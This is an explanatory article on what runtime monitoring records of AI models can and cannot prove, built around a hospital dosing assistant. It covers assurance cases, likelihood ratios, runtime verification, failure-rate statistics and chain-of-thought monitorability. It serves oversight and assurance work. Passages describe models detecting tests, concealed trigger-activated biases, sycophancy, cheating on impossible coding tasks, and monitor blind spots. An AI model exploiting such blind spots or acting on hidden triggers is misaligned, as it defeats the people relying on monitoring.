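# What runtime monitoring of AI models can and cannot show about their design and training

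## Monitoring records, assurance cases and the two kinds of evidence

Runtime monitoring means observing an AI model while it is in use. Software, human reviewers or both examine what users send to the model and what it sends back, and they store the results in a monitoring record. The record shows both when the monitor raised alerts and when it did not. Companies, regulators and auditors cite such records as evidence that a model is safe. A long record without alerts is good evidence for some safety claims, but it may be no evidence at all for others, especially claims about how a developer built and trained the model.

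Monitoring is useful because it records how a model behaves in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that developers run most tests before release in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

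Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, whether it is transparent to people and of good quality, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with regulations, and whether its large-scale effects are good for people. All six concern a system in operation. Questions about training would fall only under compliance, and only where a regulation covers training.

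### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's performance on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. These stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out.

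Developers begin by collecting data, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and may filter out private or copyrighted text. Choices at this stage determine much of the training data's provenance, which means which data went into a model, where it came from and how it was altered.

Pretraining comes next. For text, the model usually learns to predict the next fragment of a passage, across billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet work well as an assistant.

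Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward signal gives each one a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human feedback, so that training favours the answers people prefer, or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which algorithms generate, and on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation.

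A model's objective specification is what its developers set it to pursue. It consists of the intention they wrote down and the reward signals meant to express it, which may not match. For example, if the people who compare answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, the reward signals will favour agreement, whatever the written intention was.

The finished model is a file of weights that doesn't list the training documents or what earned a reward during training. The developer may keep that information in other files, but outsiders seldom have it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers make most of the advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

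### What a monitor captures

People usually use AI models through a system that combines one or more models with an interface, filters and connections to other software. A monitor typically sits inside that system, at the points where information enters or leaves a model.

Suppose a hospital offers an AI assistant for questions about medicines, and a nurse asks for the right dose of an antibiotic for a child with weak kidneys. The input is the question and any standing instructions the hospital has put before it. The model may then write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. It may also make a tool call, a request to another program, in this case a search of the hospital's drug database. The search result becomes further input. The answer to the nurse is the output. A monitor can store all of this and check it using fixed rules (such as a dose limit),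 a second model that reads the conversation, or a pharmacist who reads a sample. When a check fails, the monitor raises an alert.

A stored chain of thought can be very useful to whoever reads the monitoring record, because it includes options that the final answer leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" with a neat justification. A reasoning model first lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates and explains why it rejects two of them.

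Still, a chain of thought is text the model produced, so it counts as output. A monitoring record does not normally include the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model computes each word, and it includes nothing that happened before release.

### Assurance cases

Drawing a conclusion about safety from a monitoring record requires an argument that connects the two. Engineers have a standard form for this, the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument proceeds in steps, and a large claim may rest on smaller ones.

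In the hospital, the top claim might be that the assistant is safe for dosing questions on adult wards. It could rest on pre-release test results and on a subclaim that dangerous advice is rare in real use. The subclaim could rest on the monitoring record and on a trial of how many deliberately planted errors the monitor catches. This structure lets a critic challenge one step at a time.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising that argument around claims and evidence to the 1990s. The older alternative is a list of requirements. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft set 71 objectives for the most critical programs, without an explicit rationale for why meeting them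 is enough. Rushby concedes that the guidelines have worked. At the time of writing, investigators had traced some serious aircraft incidents to faulty requirements, but none to software that failed to meet its requirements. Safety cases are attractive for AI in large part because a list of requirements relies on experience with similar systems, and that experience may be a poor guide to a new kind of system.

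No assurance case gives an absolute guarantee, because a system might meet a potentially endless range of circumstances and the resources for checking them are limited. A good case can still show where the doubt lies. Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, "the monitor raised no alert" does not by itself imply "the assistant gave no dangerous advice". The conclusion would follow if the case added the premise that the monitor raises an alert at every instance of dangerous advice, but that premise would then need support.

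A fact that would break a step in the argument is called a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that undercut the evidence from defeaters that rebut the claim. If the hospital's monitor was switched off throughout March, the record is weaker evidence than it seemed, although the assistant may have behaved perfectly. If a pharmacist finds a stored conversation in which the assistant recommended a lethal dose, that conversation is direct evidence against the claim that no such advice occurred. Under *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published by SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, whoever maintains the case must include such contrary evidence and change the argument or the claim to account for it.

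### Process evidence and product evidence

An assurance case uses process evidence, which concerns how the system was made, and product evidence, which comes from the finished system itself. For an AI model, process evidence includes the inventory of training data, the definition of the reward signals, reviews and training logs. For a bridge, the steelmaker's certificates are process evidence and a load test is product evidence.

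A monitoring record is product evidence, and so is an interpretability result, meaning a finding about a model's internal workings. For example, researchers might train a probe, a simple classifier that detects some property from the model's internal activity. Such a finding comes from examining the finished weights, though it can be mistaken for evidence about training because it concerns the inside of the model.

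A monitoring record is behavioural evidence. It consists only of what the model output or did in situations that happened to arise. A researcher who examines the model's internals might find something that has never affected an output, but then has to establish what the finding means. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* accordingly lists operational evidence, which comes from a system in use, separately from mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour.

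| Evidence | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring record | Product, behavioural | Conversations and actions in real use |
| Results of staged tests | Product, behavioural | Outputs in situations that testers chose |
| Reading from a probe | Product, internal | Activity inside the finished model |
| Inventory of training data | Process | Files kept while preparing the data |
| Reward definitions and training logs | Process | Files and measurements from training |

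Product evidence can sometimes support a claim about the process. If a model recites a confidential document word for word, and nobody pasted it into the conversation, the document was very probably in its training data. But this infers a cause from its effect, which works only when other causes would be unlikely to produce that effect. Engineers have long disputed how much each kind of evidence should count. Habli and Kelly (2007), for instance, argue in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments* that weak assurance of the process can undermine strong evidence about the product.

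### When a record favours neither side

A monitoring record is evidence about whether a model has a property only if a model with that property would leave a different record from a model without it.

Bloomfield and Rushby put this in terms of probability. Let c be the claim and e the evidence. P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio divides the first by the second:

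likelihood ratio = P(e | c) / P(e | not c)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The idea goes back to the codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. Good used the logarithm of the ratio as the weight of evidence, so evidence with a ratio of 1 has zero weight.

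Suppose an auditor is 90 per cent confident of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees a clean monitoring record. If the record was 80 per cent likely whether the claim was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor remains 90 per cent confident. The statement "Given the record, we are 90 per cent confident" would be true but misleading, because the record added none of that confidence. If the record had instead been only 20 per cent likely when the claim was false, the likelihood ratio would be 4, the odds would rise to 36 to 1, and confidence would rise to about 97 per cent.

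Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. A team needs to show that its test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct, is sound. It offers an extensive validation of the oracle against the previous version of the software, which would otherwise seem fairly strong evidence, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without further information it has no value as evidence for the claim. This judgment is severe, since a team that built a sound oracle once might be somewhat likelier to do so again. But that reason depends on knowledge of the team and its methods, and the team would have to put it into the case and defend it.

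Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these probabilities in most cases; "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough to expose a weak step. The arithmetic is still useful for judging how much the size of a record matters. If the conversations are independent, their ratios multiply. Three million conversations with a ratio of exactly 1 each give a combined ratio of 1, so volume adds nothing. If each ratio is 1.000001 instead, the combined ratio is about 20, so a very large record can amplify a tiny difference.

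The ratio also depends on what "not c" covers, so anyone who applies the test has to say which alternative they mean. If c is the claim that a model never gives dangerous advice, it is false both for a model that gives such advice every day and for one that gives it once in ten million conversations. A clean record is much stronger evidence against the first possibility than against the second.

### The hospital's four claims

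Return to the hospital. It bought its assistant from a developer and took no part in the training. The assistant has now held 3 million conversations, the monitor has covered every one of them, and it has raised no alert. On the strength of this record the hospital wants to tell its board and its regulator four things:

- **A.** Dangerous dosing advice occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million.
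- **B.** There were no patient records in the model's training data.
- **C.** Training did not reward the model for agreeing with users.
- **D.** The model has no concealed tendency to favour one drug supplier.

The likelihood ratio for the same record can differ across the four claims. Claim A concerns what the monitor was meant to catch. An assistant that often gave dangerous advice would probably have set off an alert somewhere in 3 million conversations, so the record is evidence about A. The strength of that evidence depends on the numbers and on how good the monitor is.

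Claims B and C concern events that ended before any nurse used the assistant. The hospital has to ask whether an assistant trained on patient records would have conducted these conversations differently from one that was not, and whether the monitor would have detected the difference. The same questions apply to an assistant whose training rewarded agreement. Rao and colleagues list flattery and excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, among the problems that came to light after release, so this behaviour can show up in use. Tracing the behaviour to a reward that may have caused it is a further step.

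Claim D is about a latent disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under conditions that may not have occurred yet. The condition that brings it out is its trigger. An assistant might recommend drugs impartially until a question mentions a particular tender or date. To assess D, the hospital needs to know whether any of the 3 million conversations contained the trigger, but it does not know what the trigger would be.

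## Working out what a clean record supports

The hospital's clean record does not support its four claims equally. A monitor can only detect a violation that appears in what it observes, so the hospital has to sort the claims by whether violations would appear there. Where they would, the number of clean conversations gives an upper limit on how often violations occur. The hospital can then combine that limit with what it knew about the assistant before anyone used it.

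### Requirements on a single conversation

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks running systems against precisely stated requirements. Its basic object is the trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. For the hospital's assistant, a trace could be one conversation, message by message, with the tool calls in between. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as the set of all traces that meet some requirement. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. In their definition, every trace is infinite, and if a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

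A safety property requires that some bad event never happens. If a trace violates it, the bad event occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The assistant never recommends more than the maximum dose" is a safety property, because every violation occurs in a particular message. The bad event need not harm anyone, so a rule that a program must serve requests in the order they arrive is also a safety property.

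A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. Suppose every difficult question the assistant passes to a pharmacist must eventually get an answer. However long the nurse has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite record can show a violation. If the rule instead requires an answer within 24 hours, it is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment.

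Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines "the program never finishes with a wrong answer" and "the program finishes". An auditor can therefore split a mixed requirement and use the monitoring record for the safety part.

A monitor sees only the beginning of a trace, so *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines three verdicts. The verdict is "false" if every possible continuation would violate the requirement, "true" if every continuation would satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, a rule might say that an assistant must not give a dose until it has asked for the patient's weight. The verdict is inconclusive until the assistant does one of these things. It then becomes false if the assistant gave the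 dose first, or true if it asked for the weight first.

A monitor normally cannot return the verdict "true" for a rule of the form "never", because the next message could always break the rule. A clean record on dangerous advice is therefore inconclusive in this strict sense, even after 3 million conversations. The hospital needs statistics to learn anything more from it.

For some requirements, a monitor can never reach a verdict. A typical example is the requirement that some event happen infinitely often. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given beginning if some continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) distinguishes a weak version of this definition, which requires such a continuation after at least one beginning, from a strong version, which requires one after every beginning. Bauer and colleagues use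 the strong version. They built monitors for 97 usable formulas from a public collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors could only ever return "inconclusive" (another passage of the paper gives 44).

Bauer and colleagues also examine the common intuition that a requirement probably holds if nothing has gone wrong for a long time. This intuition has a sound basis for safety properties, because any violation would produce a verdict of false at some point. If the monitor stayed inconclusive forever, the requirement would hold. This isn't true of every monitorable property. Suppose an assistant must either give only general information forever, or give information or advice until it hands the case to a pharmacist. The monitor would stay inconclusive forever both for an assistant that gives only information, which follows the rule, and for one that gives advice forever and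 never hands over the case, which breaks it.

### Applying such rules to language models

In conventional software, a monitor can often read the relevant fact directly, such as whether a program has finished initialising. A language model's output has to be interpreted first, for example to decide whether a sentence counts as a warning or a dose. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a labeller, which may itself be a language model, to mark which relevant events occurred at each step. A logical procedure then updates the rule to what remains to be satisfied, and reports a violation if no later events could satisfy it.

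The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words like "always", "until" and "eventually". Alamdari and colleagues prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is always correct if the labels are perfect.

They tested the method on logs from AI agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. The method found violations more reliably than language models that read the whole log and judged it directly, even when a small model did the labelling and a much larger one did the judging. The correct answers in this test came from running the same logical procedure on perfect labels, so the test measured how much labelling errors matter, not whether the rules captured what people cared about.

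In a separate experiment with artificial logs, Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event had eventually followed another. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when the events were about ten steps apart, and fell to nearly chance level as the gap grew. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell when the rule was more complex. These figures may be out of date, because the models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with much stronger ones. The condition in the proof still applies to any model, so if the labeller does not recognise a dangerous dose, the logic cannot flag it and the record stays clean.

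### Requirements that compare conversations

Some requirements apply to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these hyperproperties, and one of its examples is an average response time below one second over all runs. Nobody can tell from one slow run whether the system meets this requirement, because the other runs may be fast enough to bring the average below one second.

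Claim A is similar. "This conversation contains no dangerous advice" is a safety property, which a monitor can check one conversation at a time. Claim A is about how often that property fails across all conversations, which the hospital can estimate by counting failures.

Claim D, that the model has no concealed tendency to favour one supplier, is closer to another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, noninterference. A system with secret and public users satisfies noninterference if removing the secret users' commands would leave everything the public users see unchanged. Testing this requires comparing two runs. The hospital's equivalent would be that changing a supplier's name, while keeping every medical fact the same, leaves the recommendation unchanged. A single conversation that recommends one company's drug is weak evidence of favouritism, since that drug may be the best choice.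 Comparing it with the same question under a different supplier's name would be more informative, but ordinary traffic will contain such a pair only by chance. The hospital could create pairs by resubmitting stored questions with the names swapped, but it would then be testing the assistant rather than monitoring it, and only with the names it thought to try.

### Why training history is a different kind of claim

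Claims B and C do not fit any of these categories. Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends only on its set of traces, and two models with different histories can have the same set of traces.

Suppose two training runs produce identical weights, although one used a single patient record and the other used none. This could happen if the record changed the weights so little that rounding removed the difference. The two models would then have the same probability of giving any particular answer in any conversation. Claim B, that the training data contained no patient records, would be true of one model and false of the other, but no amount of monitoring could show which.

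The same is true of claim C, that training did not reward agreement with users. If the users in the training examples were always right, a reward for agreement could give every answer the same score as a reward for accuracy. The two rewards would then produce the same model.

These examples show that behaviour generally cannot settle a claim about training. Behaviour can still make such a claim more or less probable if models trained on patient records usually behave differently from models trained without them. But someone has to establish that difference separately, because counting clean conversations does not reveal it.

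Clarkson and Schneider don't specify what a state contains, so the trace could also begin at the first step of training, with each state including the data the developer used at that step. "No patient record enters training" would then be an ordinary safety property. But checking it would have required a monitor running at the developer during training, and the hospital's monitor started later.

### Counting clean conversations

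For claim A, the hospital can calculate the probability of a clean record. Let p be the probability that a conversation contains dangerous advice. Assume for now that p is the same for every conversation, that conversations are independent, and that the monitor catches every violation. The probability that n conversations are all clean is then (1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find an upper limit on p, look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

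(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the same steps gives about 4.6/n. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figures for safety-critical software. To claim that a function fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs 30,000 uses without failure at 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 at 99 per cent.

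With 3 million clean conversations, the hospital's limit is 3 divided by 3 million, or one in a million. That is just enough to support claim A at 95 per cent confidence. One confirmed case of dangerous advice would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by 3 million, or 1.6 in a million, which would be too high to support the claim.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were one in a million or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that claim A is true, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand.

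Claim A is also weaker than it may seem. If the rate p is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in the next n = 3 million conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 95 per cent.

### Allowing for what the monitor misses

Few monitors catch everything. The sensitivity of a monitor, written s, is the fraction of violations that it catches. A conversation now produces an alert with probability s × p, so the limit becomes

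p ≈ 3/(ns)

| Sensitivity s | Upper limit on p after 3 million clean conversations | Clean conversations needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 in a million | 3 million |
| 0.9 | 1.1 in a million | 3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 2.0 in a million | 6 million |
| 0.1 | 10 in a million | 30 million |

If the hospital's monitor catches half of all dangerous advice, the record supports only an upper limit of two in a million, and supporting claim A takes twice as many conversations.

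The hospital can estimate s by planting known errors in test conversations and counting how many the monitor catches. If it plants 100 errors and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three implies that the monitor could still miss up to about 3 per cent of errors, so the hospital can only claim that s is at least 0.97. The limit on p is then 1.03 in a million, and claim A narrowly fails. Each of the two limits also has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the hospital can guarantee only 90 per cent confidence in the combined result.

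An average sensitivity can hide a kind of error that the monitor never catches. Suppose the monitor checks recommended doses against a table of maximum doses. It may catch every overdose but miss every case where the assistant left out a warning about a drug interaction. If the two errors are equally common, the average sensitivity is 0.5 and the limit looks tolerable. But for missing warnings s is 0, and the formula gives no limit, however large n is. The hospital should therefore estimate sensitivity separately for each kind of error it wants to make a claim about, using planted errors that resemble real ones.

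### What the count assumes about future use

A limit calculated from past conversations applies to future ones only under certain conditions. Under Ladkin's strict conditions, future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, the monitor must detect every failure, and no unnoticed feature of the environment may affect the result. Dong, Huang and colleagues point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022) that the reliability of a machine learning system depends on how people use it as well as on the system itself. Their calculations therefore include the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs.

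Ladkin shows how a tiny difference in inputs can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of input values switches on. In that mode the software gives the maintainer useful information but no longer performs its critical function. The operating history a customer receives will usually contain no use of this mode. If the customer's own application sometimes produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the past and future inputs are otherwise the same. The combination is a trigger in the sense of claim D, even if nobody hid it on purpose.

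In his other example, the developer of a moderately critical program assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals, and had tried to avoid such a dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A record from environments with good GPS reception would have shown no sign of the problem.

For the hospital, the most likely problem is a change in the mix of questions. Suppose that 1 per cent of next year's conversations are of a kind that never appears in the record, for instance because the hospital opens the assistant to its children's wards. The record sets no limit on the failure rate in those conversations, so on its own it cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the limit in claim A. The hospital probably has good reasons to expect a much lower rate, but they would have to come from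 other evidence.

A similar problem affects small groups within the record. If 3,000 of the 3 million conversations concerned patients on dialysis, the limit for those patients is one in a thousand, so the figure for them could be much worse than the overall one.

The hospital also should not assume that its 3 million conversations are independent tests. Suppose nurses asked 30,000 different questions 100 times each and got the same answer to a question every time. The record would then contain only 30,000 independent observations, and the limit would be one in 10,000. Real conversations vary more than this, and the same question can get different answers, so repetition would weaken a real record less.

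A clean record is also easier to use as evidence when the system returns to a fixed state after each use, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do. Ladkin describes a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it for a function that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. The number of hours is large enough, but they are not independent trials, because an operating system carries information forward from one moment to the next. If the client instead counts each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, every run probably had a unique sequence of inputs, and the client would have to show that future runs will follow the same distribution, which Ladkin considers close to infeasible.

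An assistant that begins every conversation from the same state is closer to the protection system, while one that remembers earlier conversations is closer to the operating system. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the count restarts from zero unless the hospital can show that the change does not affect dosing advice.

### Adding prior knowledge

The rule of three uses only the count. The hospital may also have evidence from before release, which it can include by using Bayes' rule, the source of the likelihood ratio.

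Consider a simple case with two possibilities. Either the model is fault-free, or it gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. Let π be the prior probability that it is fault-free. A fault-free model is certain to leave a clean record. The faulty model leaves a clean record of 3 million conversations with a probability of about 0.05, if the monitor is perfect. After the clean record,

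P(fault-free) = π / (π + (1 − π) × 0.05)

If π is 0.5, the result is about 0.95. If the hospital starts with a π of 0.9, perhaps because an auditor has reviewed the developer's training records, the result is about 0.99.

If the fault has a trigger that never occurs in the hospital's traffic, the faulty model is certain to leave a clean record too. The 0.05 in the formula then becomes 1, and the clean record leaves the probability unchanged.

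| Prior probability of "fault-free" | Fault occurs once per million conversations, perfect monitor | Same fault, monitor catches half | Trigger never occurs in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

The last column is the relevant one for claim D if the trigger is, say, a tender that has not yet taken place.

The hospital usually will not know whether the trigger occurs in its traffic. Suppose it considers a faulty model's trigger equally likely to occur once per million conversations or never. With a prior of 0.5 and a perfect monitor, the clean record raises the probability that the model is fault-free to about 0.66. Even an infinite number of conversations would raise it only to 0.67, because a faulty model whose trigger never occurs always produces a clean record. To raise it further, the hospital needs evidence about triggers, such as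 tests that deliberately look for them.

The answer also depends on which faulty model the assessor uses for comparison. If that model fails once in 10 million conversations instead of once in a million, 3 million clean conversations raise the probability that the monitored model is fault-free only from 0.5 to 0.57. An assessor could therefore make the record look stronger by choosing a faulty model that fails often.

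### Using the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from reliability research, removes much of this freedom. The assessor states only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, for example that the model is fault-free with a probability of at least 0.5. The calculation then takes the worst result that any complete set of beliefs consistent with this statement would give.

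Suppose the hospital wants to know the chance that its next 3 million conversations will contain no dangerous advice. Let x be the probability that a faulty model gets through 3 million conversations without a violation. It gets through 6 million with a probability of x². After a clean record from a perfect monitor, the chance that the next 3 million are also clean is

(π + (1 − π)x²) / (π + (1 − π)x)

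The assessor needs only the value of x that makes this expression smallest, not the true value. Spreading the belief over several values of x cannot make the result any worse. With π at 0.5, the expression is smallest, at 0.83, when x is about 0.41, which corresponds to a model that fails about once in 3.4 million conversations. A model that fails much more often would probably have failed already, and one that fails much less often would probably get through the next 3 million conversations too. The worst case is therefore a model between these two, which fails rarely enough to have a clean record so far but may well fail in the next 3 million.

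With π at 0.9, the worst result is 0.97. Without a record, the hospital could guarantee only 0.5 and 0.9, since a faulty model might fail immediately. So the clean record improves even the worst case, if future conversations resemble past ones. If next year's traffic contains a trigger that last year's did not, the guarantees fall back to 0.5 and 0.9.

The method still needs a defensible π, and a careless assessor could choose a high one. Dong and colleagues note that their earlier work offered a Bayesian way to combine prior knowledge with operating data but didn't discuss where that knowledge would come from. They propose getting it by testing robustness, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, and weighting the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. They developed this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and tried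 it on underwater and ground vehicles. For an assistant that writes free text, it is harder to say what counts as a slight change or as the same answer.

### How rare a failure can a count rule out?

Aviation and nuclear power often require failure rates far below one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. It would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. Engineers would have to run one copy for 1,141,550 years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to observe even one failure, and one failure would still be too few for reliable statistics.

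Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, because the testing time becomes manageable. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. They regard this exception as irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second.

An AI assistant is in some ways closer to the exception, because a developer can run many copies at once and pool records from many customers. If a thousand hospitals used the same model in the same way and each had 3 million clean conversations, the combined limit would be one in a billion. Checking the answers would be harder. Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Here, either pharmacists would have to do a great deal of checking, or someone would have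 to establish the sensitivity of an automatic monitor. Pooling also averages over hospitals that may use the assistant differently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise saw no way to confirm such extreme levels of dependability by observing a system. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n clean conversations the assessor's probability that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half, so 3 million clean conversations give only an even chance that the next 3 million will all be clean. For a 99 per cent chance, the assessor could look only about 30,000 conversations ahead, or would need a clean record of about 300 million conversations to look 3 million ahead.

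The conservative calculation gave 0.83 for the same period because it began with a 50 per cent probability that the model was fault-free, a possibility to which the assessor here gives no weight. Much of the confidence in a very long future therefore comes from the prior. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

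### Forecasting failures that have not occurred yet

If counting takes too long, one might extrapolate from a smaller sample. This can indicate how far a system is from a reliability target, but it doesn't make it easier to confirm that the system has reached it. Engineers have long extrapolated with reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will become as its developers repair it. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its developers removed bugs. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay roughly on a straight line. Butler and Finelli extended the line and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Even if the line held that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of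 testing.

Language models provide another kind of data, because they assign a probability to every possible answer. A tester who can read these probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give a particular dangerous answer, even when it gave a safe one. The tester can then track how the highest probability found changes as the sample of questions grows. Suppose the highest probability of a certain dangerous answer is one in 10 million among 1,000 questions, one in a million among 10,000 questions, and one in 100,000 among 100,000 questions. If the pattern continues, the worst question among a billion will produce the dangerous answer about one time in ten, which the tester can estimate even if every answer so far has been safe.

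The forecast assumes that future questions come from the same source as the sample, and that the pattern continues well beyond the data. It also needs the probabilities of answers the model did not give, but a normal monitoring record stores only the model's actual answers.

Alamdari and colleagues forecast over a much shorter range. Their monitor samples several ways an agent might continue and estimates the probability that the agent will break a rule within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, the monitor intervenes, for instance by choosing a different continuation or reminding the agent of the rule. In every combination of model and test environment, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations. Such monitoring can make a system safer while it runs, but it does not estimate how often violations will occur over millions of conversations.

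Both kinds of forecast work best when failures develop gradually, so that near misses come first. A concealed trigger may give no such warning. If the assistant favours a supplier only when a question mentions one particular tender, the probability of a biased answer may be close to zero for every other question. The worst case in the sample would then stay flat as the sample grew, until a question mentioned that tender.

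## Checking whether the record can be trusted

The hospital's upper limit on dangerous advice depends on how sensitive its monitor is. If the monitor reads the assistant's chain of thought, its sensitivity depends partly on what the assistant writes there, and the developer's training affects what it writes. Training can therefore make the monitoring record less reliable in a way the record doesn't show.

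### What a monitor gains from written reasoning

Suppose a nurse suggests an antibiotic, and the assistant searches a database and recommends it. A monitor that covers only actions and answers records the search and a reasonable recommendation. If the chain of thought contains the sentence "another drug fits better, but the nurse seems set on this one", a monitor that covers it also records why the assistant gave that answer.

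*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how much this helps. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of a model's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French. The reasoning does not have to be complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

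Their score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, the fraction of harmless cases in which it raises no alert. Plain accuracy would be misleading when violations are rare. If 3 of the hospital's 3 million conversations contained dangerous advice, a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time but would score 0. A monitor that always raised an alert would also score 0. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 scores 0.98.

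The tests need cases where the right answer is known. Some use impossible programming tasks, so a model whose code passes the checks must have cheated. Others use problems for which experts have listed every known solution method, and the monitor has to find one of these methods in the reasoning.

A third group of tests adds something to the prompt and asks the monitor whether the addition influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the time when the prompt mentions that a professor chose D. If the hint never makes the model switch away from D, it must explain at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71 per cent, of the D answers given with the hint. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so the monitor receives the maximum score for sensitivity if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71 per cent of all D answers given with the hint.

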